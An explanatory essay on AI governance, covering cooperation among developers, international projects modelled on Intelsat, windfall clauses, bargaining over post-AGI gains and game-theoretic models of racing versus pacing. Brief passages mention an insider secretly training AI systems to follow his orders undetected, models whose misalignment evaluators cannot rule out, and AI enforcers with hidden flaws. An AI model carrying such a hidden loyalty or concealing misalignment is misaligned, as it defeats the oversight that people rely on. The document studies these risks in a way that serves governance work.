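From this they derive twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, under four headings: efficiency (how much there is to share), allocation (who gets it), population (the creation of new minds), and process (how people make decisions). The table adds ways cooperation among developers could help or harm each one.

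| Heading | Desideratum | How cooperation could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress: safe superintelligence arrives, and people now alive benefit | Success becomes likelier | Benefits come later |
| Efficiency | AI safety: good techniques exist and developers use them | More time, shared findings | Shared blind spots |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilisation: someone can act in time if a failure to coordinate would cause a catastrophe | Developers can act together | The same power could serve to dominate |
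| Efficiency | Non-turbulence: politics stays orderly | Change is slower | An agreement could collapse suddenly |
| Allocation | Universal benefit: everyone exposed to the risk gets a share | Parties can promise shares early | Members may keep the gains |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity: widely acceptable causes get at least a tiny share of resources | Many parties bring many values | A merger may leave few values represented |
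| Allocation | Continuity: wealth and power don't shift too sharply | A single winner is less likely | Today's leaders become entrenched |
| Population | Mind crime prevention: nobody mistreats sentient digital minds | Careful companies lose less business | Companies may agree to ignore the problem |
| Population | Population policy: the number of digital minds doesn't grow out of control | Common limits on copying | A few companies choose which minds exist |
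| Process | Fresh thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Experts pool what they know | Fewer independent opinions |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness: decisions keep up with events | Events slow down | Joint decisions are slower too |
| Process | Adaptability: people can change rules that no longer fit | More time to change them | Members may block changes |

The case for cooperation is strongest on safety and the speed of decisions. Bostrom and colleagues want institutions that can make global decisions much faster than governments usually negotiate treaties, but they accept slower AI progress as an alternative. Few institutions can become ten times faster in a year, so slowing AI down looks more realistic.

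An agreement among companies to benefit everyone would not by itself give everyone a say in decisions about AI. Bostrom and colleagues describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk from superintelligence, so they argue that she should also share the benefits. For the decisions to be legitimate, somebody would also need to represent her, but she has no vote in American companies or elections.

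If a million digital minds had the vote and doubled their number every month, they would outnumber 100 million human voters within seven months. A democracy would have to limit copying, deny some minds an equal vote, or let anyone who could afford more copies buy influence. Waiting to choose can be dangerous because the choice would be much harder once the copies were voting.

Cooperation could do the most harm to continuity in who holds wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which fewer people hold them, from permutation, in which different people do. They point out that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. An agreement could spread power widely enough to give people that certainty, or concentrate it among whoever signed first.

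### Several companies or one national project

If several companies continued under common rules, customers could go elsewhere, employees could leave for a rival, and one company could expose another's mistakes. These checks would encourage prudence, but the companies would still compete within the rules, and spies would have several targets. Legitimacy would depend mainly on who wrote the rules. If the companies wrote them, the public would have no more say than it has now.

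A merged national project would end the race inside the country. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) explain in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that it could also make secrets easier to protect. Its effect on the race with China is uncertain, because a larger American lead might leave more time for caution or might prompt China to speed up. They find the overall balance very unclear, but tentatively conclude that one project would be worse because it would concentrate power.

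An elected government would have a better claim than a chief executive to run such a project, at least with respect to its own citizens. But national security would give it strong reasons for secrecy, and voters couldn't judge decisions they didn't know about.

Concentrated power is more dangerous than usual because AI could replace the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal normally stops a coup. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. A leader with exclusive access to systems that could hack, plan and control weapons would need few willing helpers. An insider might even train the systems to secretly follow his or her orders, and tests as weak as today's could miss it.

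The same danger could come from a company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI will at some point determine what happens next for the world. It could give power back by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. The danger grows with the speed and concentration of progress, so agreeing to slow down makes it harder for anyone to seize power, because others have time to notice and catch up, while merging makes it easier by removing rivals who might have resisted.

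*AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that coordinating on high safety standards may be harder with many developers. One compromise would be to let a single, closely monitored organisation do all frontier pretraining and sell the results to competing companies, while banning it from every other business. This would end the race in pretraining, but companies would still compete in reinforcement learning. It would also require someone strong enough to keep the organisation within its limits.

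### Intelsat

An international body could share control more widely. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines one precedent, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1962, the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up the network with other countries. In August 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system, and members invested in return for service, profits and access to the technology.

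The founders divided votes according to how much each country would probably use the system, which they estimated from international telephone calls. The United States got 60.1%. Its share would fall as others joined, but never below 50.5%, so nobody could outvote it.

The other members still had some protection, because the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes on fourteen important kinds of decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some European countries had to agree. If members couldn't agree on matters such as budgets or launches within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply, so European countries could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

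An international AI project could steer the first very capable systems towards uses that competing companies would neglect, as Intelsat did with communications satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned satellites needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. Intelsat chose a different kind of satellite, better suited to covering the whole world.

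Intelsat was a weaker example of legitimacy. The United States kept developing countries and the United Nations out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. It later accepted a smaller role under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973. These capped its share of the votes at 40%, and COMSAT began to hand over management. Competition from other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables weakened Intelsat in later decades, and its members privatised it in 2001.

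The Americans accepted this loss of control partly because they expected their technological lead to shrink anyway. They gave up later influence in exchange for control over the first decisions. With AGI, the first decisions could matter far more and the lead could grow, so a promise to renegotiate would again face the commitment problem. America's allies have more leverage now than in 1964, because AI chips depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, but much of that leverage could disappear once the United States had enough chips.

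Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapts the model to AI. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so the other members would rely on supermajority rules and shared control of the chips and AI models for protection. Their votes would protect them very little if the United States held all the chips.

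The proposal would include only democratic countries as founders. A small group can agree faster, but leaving out China would do little to stop an international race. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also acknowledges that the project might be bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. In principle, the project would still give more of the affected people a say than a merged national project would.

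### A club of companies

Companies that agree on a pace of development can gain power without merging. They would decide together when new abilities reached the public, and governments would have fewer independent experts to consult. They could also use safety rules to keep out new competitors and protect their profits. The companies' chief executives are already unusually powerful. Lovely notes that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat at the same table as the leaders of the G7 countries when they met in June 2026.

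Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, made this objection five days after Amodei called for pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think that is enough. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

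Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have a government behind them that can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a scandal. Evaluators who earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned as much as the staff, the money might come from people who had invested in Anthropic.

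METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against this, though Anthropic could have vetoed the criticism. METR also can't force Anthropic to stop, although it can embarrass the company.

In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf says he would prefer governments to hold companies liable when their products hack websites, and to enforce the law strictly, because the companies would then slow down by themselves. This could work well for accidents like those of 2026, but it is less useful against a catastrophe larger than any company could pay for, which regulators would have to prevent in advance. Strong regulation also gives power to whoever runs the government. Amodei told CBS, in an interview that Lovely quotes, that one government could abuse the technology just as easily as one company could, and that he would favour joint oversight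 by several elected governments.

Amodei's second essay, published in November, partly answers Karpf by proposing laws that would require evaluators and limit how fast models improve. It is still a company's proposal for its own regulation, and the details could favour the company. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some measure and a rival's scores 90. A law that lets each company improve by 10 points a year would slow the frontier and keep Anthropic ahead. A ceiling of 105 for everyone would also slow the frontier, but it would let the rival almost catch up within the year.

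### Does slowing down give the public a say?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would allow more time for the public debate this requires. On this view, a few companies may first have to act together to give the public time to decide.

The answer depends first on how much time developers gain. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this very substantial in such a close race, but it is very little time for a legislature. A motivated superpower negotiated Intelsat with a few friendly countries, and even that took two years for the interim agreements and four more for the permanent ones. In Gan's earlier model, a delay of up to a year stretches the transition from 18 months to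 30. Thirty months would be enough for something like the interim agreements, but not the permanent ones. Amodei expects joint governance to take years, though he has written that the powerful AI it would govern could arrive as early as 2027.

The public would also need to be able to say no. Lovely objects that companies ask people how to adjust AI but never whether to build it. Anthropic once helped gather about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to Claude's constitution, but the company decided what to do with their suggestions. A similar debate during a slowdown would give companies time but do very little for the public. Amodei's reply is much more convincing if a government can turn the result of the debate into law and companies have told people enough about their unreleased models for the debate to be informed.

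Companies could also use the delay to become harder to control. They would keep earning money from customers and buying chips, and governments might come to depend on their systems. To guard against this, a legislature could make the agreement expire after a year unless legislators voted to renew it. Companies would then have a reason to keep public support, though those that wanted to race again could wait for the agreement to lapse.

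In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both companies and governments. They argue that evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. An assembly could include someone like the girl's parents in Azerbaijan, and might start work sooner than governments could finish a treaty. But it would have no chips, police or courts of its own, so it could set the pace of AI development only if the American and Chinese governments chose to enforce its decisions.

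## Can rivals agree on how to divide the gains before they know who will win?

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares early deals about the gains from superintelligence to insurance, which people must buy before they know the outcome. A family can't insure its house against a lightning strike that has already happened, because the insurer would be certain to lose money. While two rivals both fear losing almost everything, each may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on winning it all. Once one of them is sure to win, it no longer needs that insurance.

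### What the gamble is worth

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and ending up with 10,000 units, while the loser falls to 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000.

The gamble also yields about 5,000 units on average, so the deal helps only if the first few thousand units matter more to a country than the next few thousand. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase adds the same value. If 1 unit is worth 0, then 10 units are worth 1, 100 units are worth 2, and 10,000 units are worth 4. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while a guaranteed 5,000 units is worth 3.7. Each country would accept any share above 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

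A country that is ahead can still want an even split, which gives each side 5,000 units. If its chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) units to it, or 1,585 units at 80%. Above about 92%, the gamble is worth more than 5,000 units, so the stronger country refuses an even split, though it might still accept an uneven one. At 99%, it wants at least 91% of the total, and its rival would settle for little more than one unit.

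These results depend heavily on the assumption about utility. The first row of the table shows Forethought's case, and the other two repeat the calculation for countries whose marginal utility from extra resources falls more slowly or not at all.

| How a country values resources | Certain amount worth as much as the even gamble | Highest odds at which it accepts an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 100 | 92% |
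| By their square root | 2,550 | 70% |
| Linearly (each unit counts the same) | 5,000 | 50% |

Rivals with linear utility, who value each additional unit of resources equally, gain nothing from agreeing in advance to divide the gains. Bostrom cautioned that the value people place on additional wealth may decline more slowly in the future than it does today. A leader who wanted to spread one ideology to as many worlds as possible might also have nearly linear utility. Companies may be less interested than states in this kind of insurance, because a large investor can already spread the risk by owning shares in several companies.

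The countries also have to agree roughly on the odds. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each values the gamble at about 3,980 units, and an even split still satisfies both. If each believes its chance is 95%, each demands at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 can give both that much.

### Why the leader should not wait

Waiting can reduce the average gain from a deal, though a country that is ahead might prefer to wait in the hope of negotiating from a stronger position. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news in six months will move this to either 70% or 90% with equal probability. The gain from a deal is whatever remains after each country receives the amount its gamble is worth. Today the gain is about 8,410 units. In six months it will be 9,350 if the chance falls to 70% or 6,020 if it rises to 90%, an average of about 7,680.

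If the two always divided this gain equally, the United States would get 5,790 units today. Waiting would be worth 6,090 to it, so it would hold out. China would get 4,210 today, while waiting would be worth only 3,760 to it. But China could offer the United States a larger share. If they agreed today on 6,150 for the United States and 3,850 for China, both would do better than by waiting.

Forethought proves that waiting to sign a treaty lowers the expected gain from it, whatever each side's current odds of winning. Neither side can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have included that in its estimate, and a move towards certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. The proof assumes that, while they wait, the countries learn nothing about what they want or how to write a good treaty.

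### Betting on the size of the total, or on morality

The deal between the United States and China concerns relative shares. People can also trade when their shares are fixed but they don't know how much there will be to share. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob will each get 100 units if future resources are vast and 10 units if they aren't, with equal probability. Annie values resources linearly and Bob logarithmically. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if resources are vast, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if they aren't. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob originally valued his uncertain share as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the trade raises that to 35.5. People with linear values gain nothing from agreeing to an even split with each other, but they can profit by insuring people like Bob, who value each additional unit less than the one before.

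The third kind of deal depends on moral questions. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case each unit of resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben has no such view. Each has 50 units whether or not the theory is correct. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. On average, Ben ends up with slightly more, 50.4 units instead of 50, and Ava can expect to do nearly twice as much good.

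Someone would have to rule on the moral theory. Forethought suggests that the two parties could agree in advance on a future AI model and the exact question to ask it. This seems the least practical part of the proposal, because the model's training could determine its answer, in which case its developer would decide who got paid.

Private bets of both kinds also face a legal obstacle. If a government auctions claims to new resources, as the United States began to do with radio frequencies in the 1990s, people can bet money they have now and leave it with a third party until the result is known. But if the government gives every citizen an equal claim after the transition, people's current savings may be tiny compared with those claims, so they would need to bet future income. Courts in most common law countries generally won't enforce a transfer of income from a contract that doesn't exist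 yet.

### The Windfall Clause

A deal between rivals protects only the rivals, whereas *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a promise to everyone else. The paper develops an idea that the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *windfall clause* credits to Bostrom. A company that adopts the clause binds itself to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. It makes this commitment before it has a serious prospect of earning such profits.

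The rates rise with profits, as in an income tax, but the brackets depend on gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the following schedule.

| Part of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It gives away 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. If its profit equalled half of gross world product, it would give away about 44%.

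A promise to share the gains costs little if a company makes it early enough. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value. Discounting the payments at their rate of 10% a year gives closer to $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either. If a company instead had a one in five chance of owing the same annual amount starting in ten years, the expected cost by the same method would be about $376 billion.

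That difference could also matter in court. American law gives directors wide discretion over corporate donations, and judges assess a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them. Directors would have a harder time defending a promise with an expected cost of hundreds of billions. In Britain, a clause might be difficult to enforce even if a company had adopted it early, according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, which compares English law with Delaware's.

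O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits instead might be better overall, but point out that a clause needs only the company's consent and could send money to people in other countries. They also worry that a company could use accounting tricks to avoid paying.

A windfall clause might also make the race itself safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds one to Armstrong and colleagues' model and finds that companies then effectively compete for a smaller prize. In the earlier case of five evenly matched teams with full enmity, the risk of disaster was 80%. If each team promises half the prize to good causes and values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, a rival's victory is worth half as much to it as its own, instead of nothing. Each team then chooses twice as much safety, and the risk falls to 60%. If the teams regard donations as wasted, the promise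 doesn't change the risk.

### What the companies have promised

No developer appears to have adopted a Windfall Clause, though OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019, it capped investors' returns, and its nonprofit was to own everything above the cap. In 2025, OpenAI restructured and created what its leaders called a stand-alone nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation now holds shares instead of a claim to returns above the cap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly 0.02% of the value of its holdings.

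Under OpenAI's cap on investor returns, the nonprofit would have received every extra dollar of returns once profits became large enough. It now gets only a fraction of each extra dollar, as a shareholder. The cap cost investors little while such large profits were a remote possibility, and OpenAI abandoned it once they became more likely. The signatories of a Windfall Clause could also abandon it if they were able to rewrite it.

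Anthropic has given away shares rather than promising future profits. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, which it might use for large donations to charities or direct payments to particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI's effects on employment. By its stock market debut in November, it had transferred about 847 million non-voting shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus.

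The fund's stake can grow with the company's share price, much as the rates in the Windfall Clause grow with profits. Each time the price rises by another 50% and stays there for most of 120 trading days, the board may add up to 2% of the company's shares. A hundredfold rise would pass eleven of these thresholds and could bring the fund's stake to roughly a quarter of the company.

But the board does not have to add anything. The fund is also an Anthropic subsidiary, and its first four managers will include Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and the co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good in total, but this figure includes its founders' pledges to donate 80% of their holdings, and the prospectus describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI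 companies are sketching plans*, add that a limited-liability company like the fund is exempt from the rule requiring American foundations to distribute at least 5% of their endowment.

Other proposals would give shares to the American public. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) reports that Altman suggested giving 5% of OpenAI to a national wealth fund. OpenAI and White House officials had discussed a donation of between 1% and 5% for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America. None of these proposals would help people in other countries, who would face the same danger.

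A 5% gift also does very little to slow a race. In the example with five teams, it would lower the risk from 80% to 79%, even if every company made the same gift and valued the donations fully. None of these plans gives one developer a stake in another's success. Two companies could do that by exchanging shares, although competition law might prevent it.

### Holding the winner to the deal

An early deal faces the commitment problem once the winner is known, because the winner may be too powerful to punish for breaking it. Giving away shares in advance is safer than promising to pay later, since courts already protect shareholders, but a company powerful enough to ignore courts could ignore its shareholders too. States have no court above them to enforce such a deal.

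One solution is for rivals to grow at the same pace, so that neither ever gets too far ahead for the other to challenge. Each would monitor the other's resources and retaliate against small violations. In Forethought's example, each country could go from 10 units to about 5,000 by doubling its resources nine times. If they double in step, a country that secretly doubles once ahead of schedule is only twice as strong as its rival, which may not be enough to win. But if resources double every month and inspectors take six months to notice, the cheater is 64 times as strong. This method is therefore less useful in a faster transition, unless the countries also agree to slow down.

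The SALT and START arms agreements relied on satellites and inspections to check the size of nuclear arsenals, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation. AI developers could likewise stay vulnerable by giving each other a way to disable their systems, which is close to deterrence by sabotage. A hidden project could upset this balance, and Forethought warns that the decisive technologies may be fairly easy to build in secret.

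Rivals could also negotiate in stages. A first treaty might cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again before it expires. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which helped governments sign before they knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But if one country has become much stronger by the second round of talks, it will demand far more. Expecting this, both countries would race to be the stronger one by then, and the first treaty might collapse early.

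More speculatively, each country could hand some decisions to AI systems built to carry out the agreement even against its own wishes. These systems might punish the other side's violations proportionately, or damage their own country if it cheated. To rely on them, each country would need to verify what the other's systems would do in a crisis that had never happened. Present tests aren't nearly good enough for this. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in the company's models, and a rival government would have to check systems whose owner had a strong reason to deceive it.

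Finally, the two countries could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that both helped design. Human enforcers of this kind have never been feasible, because anyone who captured one would rule the world. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI system could be tamper-proof. If it had a hidden flaw, though, no stronger force could correct it. A milder version is to merge some functions gradually, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency, so that each side depends on the other.

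Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods would work, but is more hopeful than not. A deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold. Suppose a country makes the worst-case assumption that it will be left with 1 unit if the deal collapses. With an even chance of winning and logarithmic utility, it should still accept 5,000 units if it thinks the deal has more than a 54% chance of holding. A country with an 80% chance of winning would need to be 87% confident. Weak enforcement therefore matters most to whoever is ahead, which is another reason to negotiate while the odds are close.

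### The case against signing early

The strongest reason to wait is that people may not yet understand what they are giving away. Adults don't let children take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts, because children may not grasp the consequences. Today's leaders might be in a similar position compared with people who have had years of advice from superintelligent systems. Someone might sell a claim on future resources because a comfortable life seems like enough, then find uses for far more. If AI has replaced most paid work by then, that person could not earn the resources back.

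Better-informed people can exploit others' mistakes about what a claim is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Voluntary sales of claims on the gains from AI could also lead to extreme inequality, because the staff and investors of AI companies understand the value of those claims much better than most people do.

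Forethought suggests several safeguards. People might have to pass a test of understanding before signing, though it would be hard to agree on what it should measure. Courts or AI arbiters could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what the parties knew at the time. This would protect people from being cheated, but every loser would have a reason to claim they had been confused, and a deal that is easy to cancel gives little insurance. Society could also restrict what people do with the resources they win, for example by banning their use for weapons.

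A cap on how much anyone can sign away looks more promising. Forethought's example is a rule that people may stake no more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. If the two countries applied the same limit and the winner of the 10,000 units gave the loser 1,000, then at even odds the deal would be worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 3,000 units. That is less than the 5,000 from an even split, but 30 times what the gamble is worth without a deal.

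The smaller deal has two further advantages. The stronger country would accept it with up to a 98% chance of winning, instead of 92%. The winner would also have less reason to break it, because recovering the last 10% of the total adds only about 15% as much utility as taking the other half would. Both advantages again depend on logarithmic utility. With linear utility, the winner would be equally tempted to keep every unit.

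Caps don't help people who are absent from the negotiations. Two governments or companies could divide the gains between themselves on terms that suited both, but even if they bargained wisely, the deal's legitimacy would be in doubt because others had no say in it.

### Rivals before, one power afterwards

In the chapter covered by *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom warns that cooperation before the transition may not last beyond it. This also applies to early deals to divide the gains. A deal might allow several powers to survive and quarrel later, whereas a race without one could end in a singleton, a world in which one agency makes all the most important decisions.

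An even split leaves two powers with 5,000 units each, and they could later fight over something the agreement didn't cover. Forethought still prefers it to a single winner, because a lone autocrat could impose one set of values on everybody and nobody could leave. With two systems, people could compare results, and the powers could trade where their values differed. This is a good argument for plurality as long as the powers can avoid war, which again raises the problem of enforcement.

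If rivals cooperated by building a joint enforcer, the result would also be a singleton, but both sides would have a say in it from the start. In a comment on Bostrom's common good principle, a member of the reading group argued that everyone would support sharing until somebody gained an advantage. The commenter concluded that collaboration had a chance of working only if it started early and was so intertwined that nobody could cheat and seize control.

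The 10% deal shows the problem with stopping short of that. It would divide wealth but leave one country in control, which avoids later conflict between equals and requires the winner to give up little. But the loser would receive its 1,000 units only if the winner kept paying, and it would have no way to force payment.

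## When can rivals restrain one another without being forced?

An agreement that nobody can enforce may still hold if each side would lose by breaking it. Two petrol station owners on the same road can both keep prices high without a contract, because each knows the other would match a price cut within the hour. AI developers could similarly hold one another to a slower pace if each could see a rival speed up and had time to respond.

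Some leaders of AI developers have said they would like to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh, who are economists, have since worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without such an agreement.

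### A race against a moving safety line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms face a risk of catastrophe only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and a catastrophe would end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed g, in step with safety.

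A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it develops at full speed, and its rival's full-speed development reduces them at a rate β. If both race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at only g(α − β), but without the hazard. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard, the value of each path to a firm, measured in years of its current profit, is

racing = 1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + hazard]

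pacing = 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)].

Suppose safety advances half as fast as racing firms do (g = 0.5), α − β is 4% a year and the discount rate is 10%. Pacing is then worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 years of profit. At a hazard of 1% a year, racing is worth 1 ÷ 0.07 = 14.3, so both firms would rather race. At 3%, racing is worth only 1 ÷ 0.09 = 11.1, so both would rather pace. The two are equal at a hazard of 2%, where the danger exactly cancels the extra growth. In general, two firms that are level with each other and with safety prefer pacing if

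effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard accounts for a danger that grows as capabilities pull further ahead of safety. It is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real companies, but they show how much danger profit-seeking firms might accept. A hazard of 1% a year adds up to a 26% chance of catastrophe within 30 years, yet both firms prefer it to pacing because the model includes only their own lost profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, they would start to prefer pacing at a lower hazard.

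### Why a shared preference is not enough

Two firms may race even when both would be better off if they both slowed down. A firm that slows down alone while a rival level with it keeps racing loses profits and gains no safety, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead. In Gan's model, by contrast, a company that slows down alone at least removes the danger from its own systems.

Whether restraint lasts depends on what each firm expects the other to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds three possibilities:

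- **Only racing.** Below (1 − g)(α − β), no agreement to keep pacing can sustain itself, since either firm would do better by racing whatever the other did.
- **Racing or pacing.** Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. Firms that expect restraint will pace, and firms that expect a race will race.
- **Only pacing.** Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but a plan to race in every situation is not.

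If α is 10% and β is 6%, the example's cutoffs are 2% and 5%. At a hazard of 3%, the firms are in the middle range. They could keep to the slower pace if each planned to race forever once the other sped up. A firm that broke the arrangement would then get 11.1 years of profit instead of 12.5. The threat is believable because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races, which is also what makes a race possible at this hazard.

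The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm that is already ahead. If it slows from full speed to half speed, its profits grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly, but it avoids the hazard as long as it keeps its lead. Once the hazard exceeds 5%, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, a leader has to guess whether its rival will follow if it shows restraint. One of the paper's examples begins with a leader that is level with safety and a rival slightly behind. If the leader paces and the rival joins in after catching up, both are safe from then on. But if the rival races past, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. It then gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That small difference is enough to stop a leader from pacing first if it expects its rival to race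 past.

Faster safety research helps here, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 2.5%. But in Gan's model, where companies can't reward one another for slowing down, better safety methods make them race faster.

Starting late makes restraint harder. If capabilities are already ahead of safety, the firms' existing systems remain dangerous while they wait for safety to catch up. In the example, with a hazard of 3%, two evenly matched firms would wait if safety would catch up in less than about 2.6 years. If it would take longer, both would do better by racing on. If an industry postpones pacing until the danger is obvious, its members may therefore no longer want to slow down.

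### How hidden models weaken the threat

So far, each firm has always been able to see the other's capabilities. But real companies use models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for this by letting a model stay hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. The model starts to affect profits and the hazard at deployment.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival keeps holding back. By the time the rival notices, the cheater has a lead the rival can never close if both then race. Retaliation still hurts the cheater, but it comes too late to cancel the gain. The longer the cheater can hide a model, the larger its lead becomes.

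The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with α at 10% and β at 6%.

| Hazard per year | Equilibria if capabilities are public | Longest time models can stay hidden before pacing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Only racing | Pacing fails in any case |
| 2.2% | Racing or pacing | 10 months |
| 3% | Racing or pacing | 4.8 years |
| 6% | Only pacing | No limit |

Several of these periods are long because the example describes a slow-moving industry. If growth, hazard and impatience were all ten times as high, the 10 months would shrink to one month and the 4.8 years to less than six months. Restraint that works in ordinary times could therefore fail in a rapid capability transition, even if companies hid their models for no longer than before. Secrecy also makes racing harder to rule out, because with any delay, a race between the two firms remains an equilibrium at every level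 of hazard, including 6%.

This version assumes that a hidden model harms nobody until its developer deploys it, which is doubtful when companies use their best models internally for research. If hidden models were dangerous straight away, a cheater would face the danger before it earned any extra profit, so cheating would be less attractive. But a catastrophe could then happen before the rival knew anything had changed.

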